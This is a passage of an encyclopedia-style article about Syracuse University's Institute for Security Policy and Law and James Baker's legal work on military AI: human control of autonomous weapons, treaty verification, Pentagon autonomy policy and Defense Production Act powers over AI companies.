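# The Syracuse University Institute for Security Policy and Law and its work on military AI

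## The institute, its directors and its teaching

The Syracuse University Institute for Security Policy and Law (SPL) is a research and teaching center run jointly by the university's College of Law and its Maxwell School of Citizenship and Public Affairs. It works on national security law, the domestic and international rules that grant and limit a government's powers to fight, spy and respond to emergencies. These include the law of armed conflict, the international rules on how parties to a war may fight and whom and what they may attack.

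William C. Banks, a Syracuse law professor, founded the institute in 2003 as the Institute for National Security and Counterterrorism (INSCT). James E. Baker, a former military appeals judge, has directed it since 2018. Under Baker, the institute has treated artificial intelligence (AI) as a legal problem, writing about how existing law applies to AI weapons and AI-aided decisions, what powers the government holds over the companies that build AI, where ethics codes can help, and how judges should handle AI in court. The operation is small, and the institute named four people on the grant that paid for most of its early work on AI.

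### Banks and the counterterrorism years

The institute grew out of the response to the September 11, 2001, attacks, according to *Newly Renamed Syracuse University Institute for Security Policy and Law Expands Mission* (Conrad, 2019). Banks had taught at Syracuse since 1978 and had co-written two of the field's standard textbooks, *National Security Law* and *Counterterrorism Law*. In the INSCT years, he was mainly concerned with whether rules written for wars between states could govern wars against non-state groups.

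Banks set out the problem in an edited collection, *New Battlefields/Old Laws* (Banks, 2011). The older treaties and customs assume organized armies that answer to governments, which terrorist groups, insurgents, paramilitaries and private military firms often are not. Banks and his contributors thought the resulting gaps left states with little guidance on how to respond to an enemy who targets civilians, and gave the weaker side a reason to break the rules, since breaking them worked. Banks titled his opening chapter (2011) "Toward an Adaptive International Humanitarian Law", and the collection as a whole defends the old body of law, but the contributors disagreed about how to adapt it. Gregory Rose asked whether the Geneva Conventions needed a fourth additional protocol to cover preventive detention, while Geoffrey Corn compared treating counterterrorism abroad as law enforcement with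 treating it as war.

Baker later took much the same approach to AI, starting with existing law and looking for gaps in it. But the gaps Banks identified came from a change in who was fighting, whereas AI changes how a military decides to attack. A rule about the status of insurgents is not much help with that.

Banks's writing on cyber operations comes closer to military AI. His faculty profile, Syracuse University College of Law's *William C. Banks*, lists articles on the attribution of cyber intrusions, meaning establishing who carried them out, and on when a state is responsible for them. A government that cannot identify its attacker has trouble applying the law of armed conflict, and the same difficulty could arise with software that acts without a person's direct command. Banks also wrote about drones and targeted killing, but a person still decides when a remotely piloted drone fires.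 The profile lists only a selection of his more than 160 articles and chapters, and none of the listed titles concerns autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action once activated.

INSCT's work always extended beyond the law of war. Banks led projects on economic cyber espionage and, with a United Nations counterterrorism body, on foreign terrorist fighters. In 2010 the institute guided the creation of a graduate certificate in postconflict reconstruction, open to graduate students in every field (Syracuse University, 2010). The following year it hired Vice Admiral Robert B. Murrett, a former head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, as deputy director (Syracuse University, *INSCT welcomes new deputy director, Vice Adm. Robert B. Murrett*, 2011).

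### Baker's route to AI

Syracuse University (2018) announced in May of that year that Baker would succeed Banks in the fall. (He is not the James Baker who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment and joined the AI company Anthropic in 2026.)

Baker served on active duty as a Marine infantry officer from 1982 to 1985, and as a reservist he was the principal author of a revised Marine Corps manual on counterinsurgency. After law school he worked as a State Department attorney, then moved to the White House, where he was deputy legal adviser to the National Security Council from 1994 and legal adviser from 1997 to 2000, as a career civil servant. He advised the president on intelligence, counterterrorism and military operations, and coordinated the different departments' lawyers on national security questions. He then spent fifteen years on the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces,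 which reviews courts-martial, where he wrote almost 300 opinions and was chief judge for the last four years.

Baker spent long periods as a White House lawyer, who can still change the plan for a strike if told beforehand, and as an appeals judge, who can only say who was at fault after the damage is done. Having done both jobs may explain his interest in process, meaning who has to be consulted, in what order, and how early. His publications reflect that interest. His curriculum vitae, Syracuse University College of Law's *James E. Baker*, lists a 2002 article on how lawyers advise presidents in wartime, which uses the Kosovo campaign as its case, and another from the same year called "National Security Process and a Lawyer's Duty". In 2008 he wrote about getting a new administration "law ready" during a presidential transition.

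By March 2019 Baker had extended the theme to computers, in a keynote to US Cyber Command's lawyers titled "The Turing Test (of Process): Cybersecurity Law and Policy at Machine Speed". Speed is a problem for anyone with his views, because a system that finds and strikes a target in seconds leaves no time to call a lawyer. The legal advice has to come earlier, when engineers design the system and commanders decide how to use it. Baker uses the term "centaur's dilemma" for the wider problem of how to gain AI's security benefits, above all speed, without losing control of the consequences. He still teaches the general point to officials, and in June 2026 he led a session for military leaders on law as a national security tool, according to Syracuse University's *Maxwell's National Security Management Course Prepares Military Leaders* (2026).

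He was working on AI before the institute hired him as director. In 2017 and 2018 he was a consultant to the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research agency of the US intelligence community, under a subcontract through the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton. He produced a 250-page report on the laws, norms and codes of conduct relevant to emerging technology, mainly AI. In the same academic year he held a fellowship at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where he researched *The Centaur's Dilemma*, his book on AI and national security law. He gave a lecture there in March 2018 called "A Dangerous Nonchalance: Artificial Intelligence and National Security Law".

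### The new name and the AI grant

The institute began turning toward technology while it was still called INSCT. It appointed five distinguished fellows during that time, including Lala Qadir, a lawyer in the AI practice of the firm Covington & Burling. Baker told Syracuse University that the fellows would widen the institute's reach in emerging technology, data privacy and cybersecurity. The institute took its present name in November 2019. The law dean, Craig Boise, said at the time that he was particularly excited about the expansion into emerging technologies, and mentioned two other new areas, the private practice of security and diversity in the intelligence community.

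Money arrived at about the same time. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research center at Georgetown University, made a $500,000 agreement with SPL, with Baker as the principal investigator. Syracuse University Institute for Security Policy and Law describes it as a two-year grant for research on AI and national security law, ethics and policy. The people it names are Baker, Murrett, the law professor Laurie Hobart and a research fellow, Matthew Mittelsteadt. It lists these products:

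- *The Centaur's Dilemma*, Baker's book (Brookings Institution Press, December 2020)
- "National Security Law and the Coming AI Revolution", a one-day symposium with CSET in October 2020, and a report on it
- *AI Verification*, by Mittelsteadt, on checking whether countries comply with AI arms control (February 2021)
- *A DPA for the 21st Century*, by Baker, on the Defense Production Act (April 2021)
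- *Ethics and Artificial Intelligence*, by Baker (April 2021)

CSET also published *AI for Judges*, by Baker, Hobart and Mittelsteadt, in December 2021.

That is a respectable list for a half-million-dollar grant. However, CSET paid for the research, published several of the results, and had Baker as a distinguished fellow from 2019 to 2022, so publication by CSET is not an independent endorsement. Baker records the CSET papers as peer-reviewed, and the arrangement is not unusual for policy research.

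The AI work continued after the grant ended, but more slowly and with fewer people. *AI for Judges* was followed in 2023 by a guide for the Federal Judicial Center, written by the same three people. In 2025, Baker and Hobart wrote the AI chapter of a reference manual on scientific evidence, and Hobart published "AI, Bias, and National Security Profiling" in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*. According to the College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence at Syracuse Law*, she argued that AI systems in national security can reproduce human bias on a large scale and that current civil-rights law is poorly equipped to address this. She also called for clear regulation and accountability measures, according to the institute's *News & Events*. Baker's recent work includes a chapter on the next ten years of national security AI and an article in the *Chicago Journal of International Law*, both from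 2025. The article pairs two scenarios, the loss of space systems and biological weapons designed with AI.

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the institute has devoted much of its attention to the war. SPL built a network of scholars, universities and civil society groups that now includes people in or from thirteen countries, including Norway and Georgia. Of the twelve articles and reports that Baker lists for 2022 through 2025, six are about Ukraine and two are about AI, but all three book chapters he lists for 2025 concern AI or emerging technology. The two lines of work sometimes overlap. One of SPL's partners is the law school of Tallinn University of Technology in Estonia, which specializes in cybersecurity and technology law, according to Syracuse University College of Law's *Institute for Security Policy and Law Impacts War in Ukraine*.

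### Certificates and courses

By November 2019, more than 700 students had graduated from SPL's programs. It then offered three certificates, in national security and counterterrorism law, security studies, and postconflict reconstruction. Students earn these certificates in addition to a degree.

The largest award SPL helped to win in 2019 was for teaching and recruitment, not AI. The federal government named Syracuse an Intelligence Community Center for Academic Excellence and awarded it up to $1.5 million over five years, three times the value of the CSET agreement. Murrett was principal investigator and Baker his co-lead. Conrad reported that the program aimed to bring a more diverse group of students into intelligence and security careers. Syracuse led a consortium whose other members were Wells College, Norfolk State University, John Jay College of Criminal Justice and the engineering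 school of the City College of New York.

The law certificate is the institute's main program. For 2026-27, the institute's *Certificate of Advanced Study in National Security and Counterterrorism Law* (2026) requires students to take 15 credits, write a substantial paper on a security topic and complete a capstone project. Six of the credits come from a list of seven "required" courses, including Emerging Technologies and Global Security. Six credits usually means two courses, so a student can earn the certificate without taking the one on technology. AI appears once in the program description, at the end of a list of cybersecurity topics. The security studies certificate is shorter, at 12 credits, and is also open to graduate students outside the law school.

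The technology course is almost certainly the one listed on Baker's CV as "AI, Synthetic Biology, Emerging Technologies and Global Security." (Synthetic biology is the design or redesign of living organisms.) That title is the best public guide to the course's contents, because Syracuse University's catalog, *Law (LAW)*, lists it as three credits but doesn't describe it. Baker's 2025 article on AI-enabled biological weapons suggests that he teaches AI and synthetic biology together because each makes the other more dangerous.

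Students interested in military AI would have to assemble part of their program themselves. The catalog includes a seminar on the law of armed conflict, with practical exercises and a research paper, and Mary Szto is due to teach Artificial Intelligence Law and Ethics in spring 2027. SPL lists neither course as required or elective for the 2026-27 certificate, but students can ask for other courses to count. The technology course is not offered in spring 2027, according to Syracuse University College of Law's *JD Residential and LL.M Course Schedule Spring 2027*, and Baker will be teaching space law.

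SPL also brings in practitioners. In November 2026 Baker interviewed Akmal Ali, a 2006 law graduate whose companies manage risk for large sports and entertainment venues. The interview touched on small drones as a new threat to those venues, according to Syracuse University College of Law's *Institute for Security Policy & Law Hosts Akmal Ali L'06 for Discussion*.

### Syracuse's other AI institute

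Syracuse has a second institute with an obvious interest in autonomous weapons, the Autonomous Systems Policy Institute (ASPI). The university launched it in 2019, the year SPL was renamed, and based it in the Maxwell School. By mid-2023 it had more than 60 affiliated researchers from fields including engineering, the social sciences, communications and law, according to *Amid the Rapid Rise of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Rodgers, 2023). One of them, Johannes Himmelreich, studies the ethics of self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. Another, the political scientist Baobao Zhang, planned a 40-hour exercise in which 40 randomly selected American adults would learn about AI systems and deliberate on how to classify their risks. SPL's researchers mostly work from statutes, treaties and government practice, so the two groups could learn from each other.

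Hamid Ekbia, who trained as an engineer and holds a doctorate in computer science and cognitive science, became ASPI's director in July 2023. The institute later joined a federal consortium on AI safety whose members included OpenAI and Apple (Maxwell School, *Syracuse University Named to Federal AI Safety Consortium*). It was still active in March 2026, when Ekbia cited a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon as evidence of the limits of self-regulation by AI companies (Syracuse University, *Artificial Intelligence* news page). The Maxwell School also added an undergraduate minor in AI policy, open to students from across the university from 2025-26 (Ruddy, 2025, *New AI Policy Minor to Grapple With Analytical, Ethical Questions*). Faculty connected with ASPI, led by Zhang, had been working toward such a minor since at least 2023.

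ASPI and SPL have few documented links. They share a school and a dean, and ASPI has some law faculty among its affiliates. But Rodgers mentions neither SPL nor any of the four researchers on its AI grant in a long account of ASPI's people and projects. The only partner SPL names for that grant is CSET, in Washington.

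## Keeping human control of AI weapons and decisions

*The Centaur's Dilemma* (Baker, 2020), Baker's fullest work on AI, is a book for officials and lawyers who are not technical specialists. It builds on a 2016 statement by the US secretary of defense that the Pentagon would not use lethal autonomous weapons without a person in or on the loop unless another state did so first. A person in the loop approves each attack, while a person on the loop watches the system and can stop it. The Pentagon calls this pairing of person and machine a centaur, after the half-human, half-horse creature of Greek myth. The machine tracks and calculates, and the person adds judgment, strategy and intuition.

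This pairing creates the centaur's dilemma. A machine may lose some or all of its advantage if it waits for a person, but if it doesn't wait, it may strike the wrong thing without anyone having chosen that strike. Baker thinks officials must therefore decide when to rely on the machine alone and when to use it to assist a person, and must find a way to control a technology that acts at machine speed, sometimes without a clear explanation.

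### Forty drones in a minute

In a hypothetical attack, 40 drones reach a military base over 60 seconds, and the operator of its defenses needs 10 seconds to check and approve each shot. The operator can approve six shots in that time, so even if all six hit, 34 drones get through. Seven operators could approve 42 shots between them, but the attacker could then send 80 drones.

Suppose instead that the system fires on its own and the operator can veto a shot. If a proper check still takes 10 seconds, the operator checks six shots and the system fires the other 34 unchecked. The base is much safer, but the veto is meaningful for only about one shot in seven. When the operator runs out of time, the system now fires by default instead of holding fire.

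The commander could also set rules in advance. The system might fire only at uncrewed aircraft below a certain size, inside a marked area, for the next two hours, and stop if it detects a crewed aircraft. The commander would then have time to think before making a decision that covers all 40 drones. But the commander has to foresee difficult cases, such as a friendly drone of the same size flying home, which the rules would also allow the system to shoot. A sensible commander would probably combine advance rules with an operator who can shut the whole system down.

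Baker favors different arrangements for different uses of AI. Software that defends a computer network is effective only if it can act instantly and alone, he writes in *Promise and Peril* (Baker, 2025). But he thinks nobody sane would hand the use of nuclear weapons to an AI system, even though time would be short there too. He tells officials to ask what the use is, what AI does better, what people do better, and what people do better with a machine's help. These questions help sort cases, but they don't settle how many mistaken shots a commander should accept in return for speed.

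Baker also takes a broad view of what counts as human control. Handrinos (2024) reports in *Lawfully Speaking Returns* that Baker, in a lecture at Carnegie Mellon University, urged his audience to find the point of human control in each use of AI, which he said is always there. In his view, even an autonomous system has one, because a person decided to build it and turn it on. That is true, but in that sense the person who turned on the base's defenses controlled all 40 shots, including any that hit a friendly drone. Baker expects more general AI to change this, and he wants lawmakers to consider outright prohibitions before a capability exists and people have a stake in avoiding limits on it.

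### Process as the remedy

Baker groups the dangers under six headings:

- people misunderstanding or misusing complex technology
- global instability, along with more powerful authoritarian governments
- arms races
- cheaper, and therefore more likely, conflict
- machine speed making existing faults in security decision-making worse
- in theory, unfriendly or superintelligent AI

He says national security law has three purposes. It gives officials authority to act and limits that authority, sets a process for making decisions, and expresses legal values, many of which he thinks also serve security. At the invented base, the law would determine who may switch the defenses to automatic fire and against which targets, who must test the system and give advice beforehand, and what protection civilians are due.

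Baker pays most attention to process, and proposes a "Turing test" of the US government's ability to make decisions, after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine could pass for a person in conversation. To pass, the government needs processes that run day to day, bring in private companies, and can move at machine speed when needed and at human speed when that is wise. He describes the change as one from "Daniel Webster's imminence to Alan Turing's instantaneousness". Webster, as secretary of state in the 1840s, limited self-defense to threats that leave no moment for deliberation. Baker's test is rather loose, since people mostly disagree about when it is wise to slow down.

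Because legislation always lags behind technology, Baker prefers laws that require procedural checkpoints to laws that dictate results or regulate one technology. A statute about a particular kind of drone will soon be out of date, but a requirement that a named official certify each autonomous system as safe could last for decades. In his 2025 article, he suggests such a requirement and suggests that developers demonstrate a system in a closed environment, or let a "red team" attack it to find faults, before anyone deploys it. The weakness is that officials can complete every step and still approve a bad weapon.

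### Law borrowed from other weapons

Where no law deals with AI directly, Baker looks for existing rules to adapt. One is the weapons review, in which lawyers check that a new weapon can comply with the law of armed conflict before a military uses it. He considers whether governments could apply something similar to security uses of AI generally. Early review would suit AI in one respect, because lawyers could still get a system's design changed. But a rifle stays the same after it passes review, while developers may retrain AI software or commanders may move it somewhere new. A speaker at the institute's 2020 symposium gave the example of a drone trained in the desert and unprepared for the jungle, according to the institute's *National Security Law and the Coming AI Revolution* (2021).

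Timothy Litka, an Army lawyer, asked in his review of *The Centaur's Dilemma* whether the government has people who can review AI weapons, and whether they can do so during research and development.

Command responsibility makes commanders answerable for crimes by their forces that they knew or should have known of and failed to prevent or punish. Applying it to AI is attractive because it places the duty on someone with the power to prevent harm. But the doctrine applies only when a subordinate has committed a crime, and a machine can't commit one. It is also hard to establish what a commander "should have known" about a neural network whose own developers can't fully explain how it works. The symposium's armed conflict panel took the simpler position that the commander who authorized the system's use is responsible for violations. In a later session, a panelist thought people paid too much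 attention to criminal liability for AI accidents and preferred administrative inquiries, such as inspector general investigations. These don't require proof of intent and can correct an organization's failures, so they seem better suited to accidents that no one person intended.

Baker draws several practices from nuclear arms control: agreed doctrine, secure command, verification, and measures that build confidence between rivals. Bunnell (2022), in *Preparing National Security Officials for the Challenges of AI*, points out that the comparison is weaker on speed, since leaders facing a nuclear attack may have minutes, while competing algorithms may act in nanoseconds. When events move that fast, Baker favors setting rules in advance, as in the drone example. Bunnell quotes him as writing that "pre-delegation to humans and to machines in the form of code is essential". Bunnell also takes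 from Baker's book the lesson that arms agreements can reduce risk without being universal or legally binding.

Biological and chemical weapons also resemble AI because the same knowledge and equipment have peaceful uses. However, inspectors can count and destroy chemical shells, but not software that anyone can copy. In *Two Terribles*, an article on AI-enabled biological weapons and the loss of space systems, Baker (2025) considers the law on both threats undeveloped. The space scenario begins with US confirmation in May 2024 that Russia was developing a satellite to carry a nuclear device. Baker calls the article a "warning order", the military term for advance notice of an operation. He wants national security lawyers across the government, not just specialists, to take up these problems.

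A grassroots campaign against antipersonnel mines led to the Ottawa Treaty. In his review of *The Centaur's Dilemma*, W. Renn Gade, general counsel of the Defense Intelligence Agency, wrote that Baker uses the treaty to show US policymakers the consequences of diplomatic inaction when public opinion has moved past them. Campaigners could do the same with autonomous weapons. But a mine is a cheap, recognizable object, and an army can give it up without giving up much else. The software that steers a weapon may be similar to the software that steers a supply truck, so militaries will be much less willing to give it up.

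All three reviewers recommended the book. They had all worked as government lawyers, the readers Baker had in mind, so their praise is good evidence that such readers find the book useful, but weaker evidence that its proposals would work. Litka wrote that it asks "a lot more questions than it answers", and Gade wrote that Baker doesn't claim to offer a universal solution. Baker would probably agree with both, since he presents the book as a briefing for generalists and a starting point.

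### Inspecting a drone

A treaty on AI weapons would need some way of catching cheats. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, written under the institute's grant, tackled one part of the problem: how an inspector could establish that AI does not control a particular function of a machine. Other experts had assumed that inspectors would need to see all of a weapon's software, which no military would allow. Mittelsteadt's idea was to open only the parts that matter. For a drone that must not fire without a person's approval, it would work like this:

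1. The parties agree which function to restrict, in this case the release of weapons.
2. Engineers divide the drone's systems into "verification zones", which inspectors may examine, and "quarantine zones", which stay secret. The weapons release system goes in a verification zone. The operating system and fuel management can stay secret, and inspectors assume that any secret part might contain AI.
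3. Engineers build a checkpoint through which every instruction to the weapons must pass.
4. An inspector examines the code of the weapons system for AI, then traces where its instructions come from.
5. If a firing instruction can come from a secret zone, the drone fails, because AI might have sent it. If firing instructions can come only from an open zone under human control, the drone passes.

Software is easy to change after an inspection, so Mittelsteadt suggested recording a cryptographic hash of the approved code, a digital fingerprint that lets a later inspector detect changes. He also suggested monitoring the radiation that electronics give off as they run, since an unusual pattern could reveal tampering.

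Mittelsteadt acknowledged that most existing weapons aren't built from cleanly separated components, that the checkpoint could slow them down, and that opening up code creates cybersecurity risks. He also proposed a quicker inspection that checks only for specialized AI chips, but this could miss small drones that run AI on ordinary processors. He called his ideas a starting point for engineers to test and accepted that a determined state could cheat. He considered verification worthwhile if it catches serious violations in time to respond or makes cheating riskier.

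The inspector can confirm that a person gave the order to fire, but not that the person thought about it. Mittelsteadt would even allow a "centaur checkpoint" that accepts target coordinates from an AI system and blocks only its order to fire, so an operator who presses the button each time coordinates appear would satisfy the inspector. A treaty of this kind would also limit the hypothetical base to six approved shots a minute per operator, which would give states that fear drone swarms good reason to refuse it.

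### A new treaty or existing law

Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons often argue on ethical grounds that only people should decide to use force. They also worry that faulty or badly tested systems could do great harm. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, consider a total ban on military AI unworkable but think states could prohibit some uses, if they agreed exactly which ones and could check on each other. Such checks have long been difficult, they write, because the openness that reassures a rival may also show it where to attack. According to an article in War on the Rocks, AI makes this worse because solving one verification problem can aggravate another.

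Some experts want binding limits on military AI. In September 2025, a global commission recommended that military AI comply with international law, that humans be responsible for it from design to use, and that no AI program ever be able to authorize a nuclear strike. The think tank CIGI described the proposals in 2026 in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

At the 2020 symposium, however, at least one member of the armed conflict panel said the world did not need clearer treaty obligations on autonomous weapons. This panelist said the existing principles work well because they apply to any technology, while a treaty written for current machines could be a poor fit for later ones. The panelist also saw reason to believe that US adversaries would try to stay within the existing framework. Another member expected rivals to be pragmatic, since even a government that cares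 little about civilians doesn't want weapons that fire on its own troops.

That last argument supports cooperation on reliability, but it gives less support for protecting civilians, because a weapon that never hits its own side can still kill many bystanders. The panel's report also records "significant gaps", beyond broad principles, in how to develop, field and operate teams of people and machines lawfully. So the law may adequately state what armies owe civilians while giving a drone operator very little guidance.

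The panel was more hopeful about AI in cities, where it might help soldiers tell civilians from fighters and time strikes for when fewer people are nearby. Panelists warned that the systems of 2020 were not reliable enough to learn from live data and guide targeting as conditions changed, especially if an enemy was trying to deceive them. They also doubted that the law requires a weapon's AI to be explainable. They thought an operator needs to know what the weapon will do, and that its reliability may matter more for this than an explanation of how it works. The institute published these informed opinions without attribution and did not seek consensus, and some of the technical judgments are now old.

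Baker's approach falls between these positions. He starts from existing law but thinks it leaves too much unsettled, and he would fill the gaps mainly with required procedures. His 2025 article advises legislators to choose a tool, a prohibition or a process for each use of AI. His approach is more flexible than a general ban, but it depends on governments following their own procedures when they are in a hurry.

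### The Pentagon's rules in 2026

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, is close to the kind of rule Baker favors. It dates from 2012, but a panelist at the 2020 symposium said that no weapon had yet completed its review process. A January 2023 revision spelled out which autonomous weapons need extra approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. According to the Department of Defense, one official called the revision "a clarification, not a major change". Breaking Defense reported that the text grew from 15 pages to 24, adding a flowchart of decisions and a new working group but no major new limits. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. That wording doesn't require a person to approve every shot, so any of the three arrangements in the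 drone example could, in principle, meet it.

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and the Pentagon to update the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The Pentagon had 90 days, until early September, NOTUS reported in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rapid update, asking how the Pentagon would protect troops and allies if it fielded weapons sooner, shortened testing, or left commanders less room for judgment (Gallego, 2026). By July, a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

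Part of the dispute is about definitions, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for a more modest update. Relying on procedure has a weakness here, because the definitions help determine which weapons go to senior officials for review. The Pentagon could exempt a whole class of weapons by changing a definition, without removing any step from the process. Outsiders might not notice such a change. DefenseScoop found that the Pentagon had said little about how it applies the directive or which weapons it has reviewed.

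Hegseth has also tried to speed up purchases. In November he issued guidance on the Pentagon's slow approvals for buying and fielding weapons that shoot down drones (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Faster approvals would help a base that has 40 drones approaching and no working defense. But if a weapon fires under rules set in advance, people exercise most of their control through testing and legal review, and nobody can make up for a skipped test during a 60-second attack. Baker warned in 2020 that evenly matched rivals would take shortcuts in time and safety to gain small advantages in speed.

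The symposium panel's view that states showed little interest in completely autonomous systems is also out of date, given the Pentagon's plans. Hegseth has proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and an internal memo two months later set near-term deadlines for it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive in 2023, is less worried about killer drones than about generals who trust their dashboards too much, according to ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. Rules about who or what may fire would do little to prevent such overtrust, because a person still gives the order. It fits better under the first of Baker's six risks, that people misunderstand their tools.

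In April 2026, during a two-week ceasefire in the US-Israeli war with Iran, Baker discussed the law of targeting in an interview in Marquette (2026), *Military Law Expert on Unlawful Orders and the Iran Ceasefire*. He called Trump's threats to destroy Iranian civilization and all the country's power plants unprecedented and harmful to the US military. He also criticized Iran for firing missiles and drones indiscriminately at civilian buildings. He said each target needs its own assessment of necessity, proportionality, military purpose and civilian status. He added that service members must refuse clearly illegal orders, and that senior commanders could be held responsible for their subordinates' violations.

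He didn't discuss AI in that interview, but the duty to assess each target and the duty to refuse are both difficult to reconcile with machine speed. A soldier at the trigger can decline to fire, but when a weapon follows rules set in advance, the people who can refuse are mostly those who write the rules, approve them or turn the weapon on.

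## Government power over AI companies, and the ethics codes that fill the gaps

Companies that build AI can also refuse military work, or sell their software with limits on how the customer may use it. Two of Baker's papers under the CSET grant deal with this problem. One covers the government's power to make companies help, and the other covers ethics codes and similar ways of encouraging restraint where no law requires it.

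In *A DPA for the 21st Century*, Baker (2021) examined the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 statute that lets the president direct parts of private industry for national defense. Congress wrote it with steel and tanks in mind, but has renewed it more than 50 times and extended it to critical infrastructure and technology. Three of its original seven parts, Titles I, III and VII, are still in force. Baker concluded that the act already covers AI.

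### What the government can order, buy and ask

Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the government move its orders to the front of a company's queue. The Pentagon does this routinely, rating about 300,000 contracts a year "DO", meaning critical to national defense. A higher rating, "DX", needs approval from the secretary or deputy secretary of defense.

Suppose a chipmaker can produce 1,000 chips this month and has promised them all to a commercial customer. The Pentagon, which already has a contract with the firm, places a DX order for 200 chips and a DO order for 300. The chipmaker must fill the DX order first and then the DO order, which leaves 500 chips for the commercial customer. If that customer sues for breach of contract, the DPA protects the chipmaker.

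Title I also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, which could mean deciding who gets the other 500 chips. The president can control a material's general distribution in the civilian market only after finding that it is scarce and essential to national defense, and that there is no other way to meet defense needs. Baker suggested using Title I to secure general-purpose chips as companies turned to specialized ones, and to give the government priority access to cloud computing in a crisis. A separate energy provision might help get electricity to data centers.

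Under Title III, the government can pay for production through loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies. The president must first make seven findings, including that industry can't or won't supply what is needed in a reasonable time without help. To Baker, the obvious candidates were American chip factories and the machines that etch the most advanced chips. Only one company, in the Netherlands, makes those machines. He also suggested guaranteed purchases of labeled data (examples people have tagged so a model can learn from them) for military and intelligence uses.

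The findings give a president wide discretion. In 2025 Congress set aside $1 billion for DPA purchases, and the Trump administration has since directed much of it to energy projects that it and Republican lawmakers favor, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). The spending includes $42 million for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York and up to $425 million for 13 coal-fired power plants. A definition of national defense that covers a gas pipeline surely covers a chip factory too, but its breadth also makes it easy to spend the money on political favorites.

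Title VII lets the government survey companies and, if necessary, subpoena their records. Baker thought this power could matter as much for AI as Title I. Officials could ask companies about their research and use the answers to predict a "breakout", a sudden advance that gives one country a decisive security advantage. The Commerce Department had not published a survey of American AI since 1994. Baker expected objections because many AI companies had never been part of the defense industry. When President George H. W. Bush signed a renewal of the law in 1992, he warned that peacetime surveys would intrude on business owners and workers.

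Title VII also lets the government bring in unpaid outside experts and train a reserve of them for emergencies. Baker liked this because federal salaries could not compete with those in industry. Under a special hiring waiver, the government could pay at most $207,000, while a leading technology firm might pay a new computer science PhD $600,000. Title VII is also the legal basis for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign takeovers of American businesses for security risks. Between 1990 and the publication of Baker's paper, presidents blocked six deals, all with some Chinese involvement. He wanted the committee to include AI experts and to consider who gains access to data and cloud services as well as who buys the hardware.

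### Questions for Congress

Baker listed twelve issues for lawmakers to settle. The most important is whether a company must accept a new government contract or supply something it doesn't normally make. Title I refers to "performance under contracts", which suggests existing contracts, but it also lets the president "require acceptance and performance", which suggests new ones. Commerce Department rules require companies to accept rated orders but seem to exempt items a company doesn't supply. Federal emergency officials read the law broadly. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the government handled the problem case by case, and Ford and General Motors made ventilators in partnership with companies that already knew how.

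Baker thought the text could be read either way. If Congress wants to force companies to make unfamiliar products, he argued, it should say so clearly and decide who bears the risk if the product fails. He read the DPA's protection against lawsuits as not covering injury claims, which would leave an AI company open to those claims if it were ordered to adapt a chatbot for the battlefield.

Baker also worried about the breadth of the president's allocation power. The president may allocate goods and services in whatever manner, on whatever conditions and to whatever extent he considers necessary. Baker called this language that government lawyers "sneak into legislation when no one is watching". Apart from earmarking civilian aircraft for emergencies, the executive branch appears not to have used the power since the Korean War. Baker suspected that its breadth made presidents hesitant to use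 it. He wanted the Justice Department to give its view of the power's limits and Congress to write some guidance.

Baker also asked whether the DPA covers universities outside existing grants and contracts, whether a DPA order can override health and safety laws, and how to set a fair price in an emergency. He thought the section on voluntary agreements, which lets companies cooperate without breaking antitrust law, was so confusing that it deterred people from using it. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in August 2020 to coordinate supplies of protective equipment and vaccines, and Baker thought an AI breakthrough might call for something similar.

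The act has some protections against abuse, and Baker listed these:

- Most powers expire unless Congress renews them, generally every five years.
- Companies don't have to accept less than fair market value.
- Federal courts can hear disputes and issue injunctions.
- Only the president can use certain powers.
- A government committee reports to Congress each year.
- The government keeps survey answers confidential if the company asks.

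These protections are reasonable, but several are weaker than they look. Baker himself said that fair market value is hard to determine in an emergency, and he wanted faster and more detailed reports to Congress on a president's emergency use of the act.

He didn't want the government to use all these powers on AI companies at once. He thought allocation might be appropriate in a war, or if another country made a decisive AI breakthrough, while surveys and production money could be useful right away. He mainly wanted a public debate before any crisis, so that companies would know what to expect and the government would not lose time in court.

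### The 2023 reporting requirement

President Biden tried the mildest of these powers first, using Title VII in his October 2023 executive order on AI to make AI companies report on their training activities, red-team test results, and model weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves). Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that Republicans sharply criticized even this as overreach. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

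The requirement came close to what Baker had proposed, and it set a precedent for applying the DPA to AI, but it lasted only as long as the White House supported it. A reporting duty that Congress wrote into the statute would have survived the change of president. Baker had asked Congress to debate whether the government should inquire into private AI research at all, and with what safeguards.

### The threat against Anthropic

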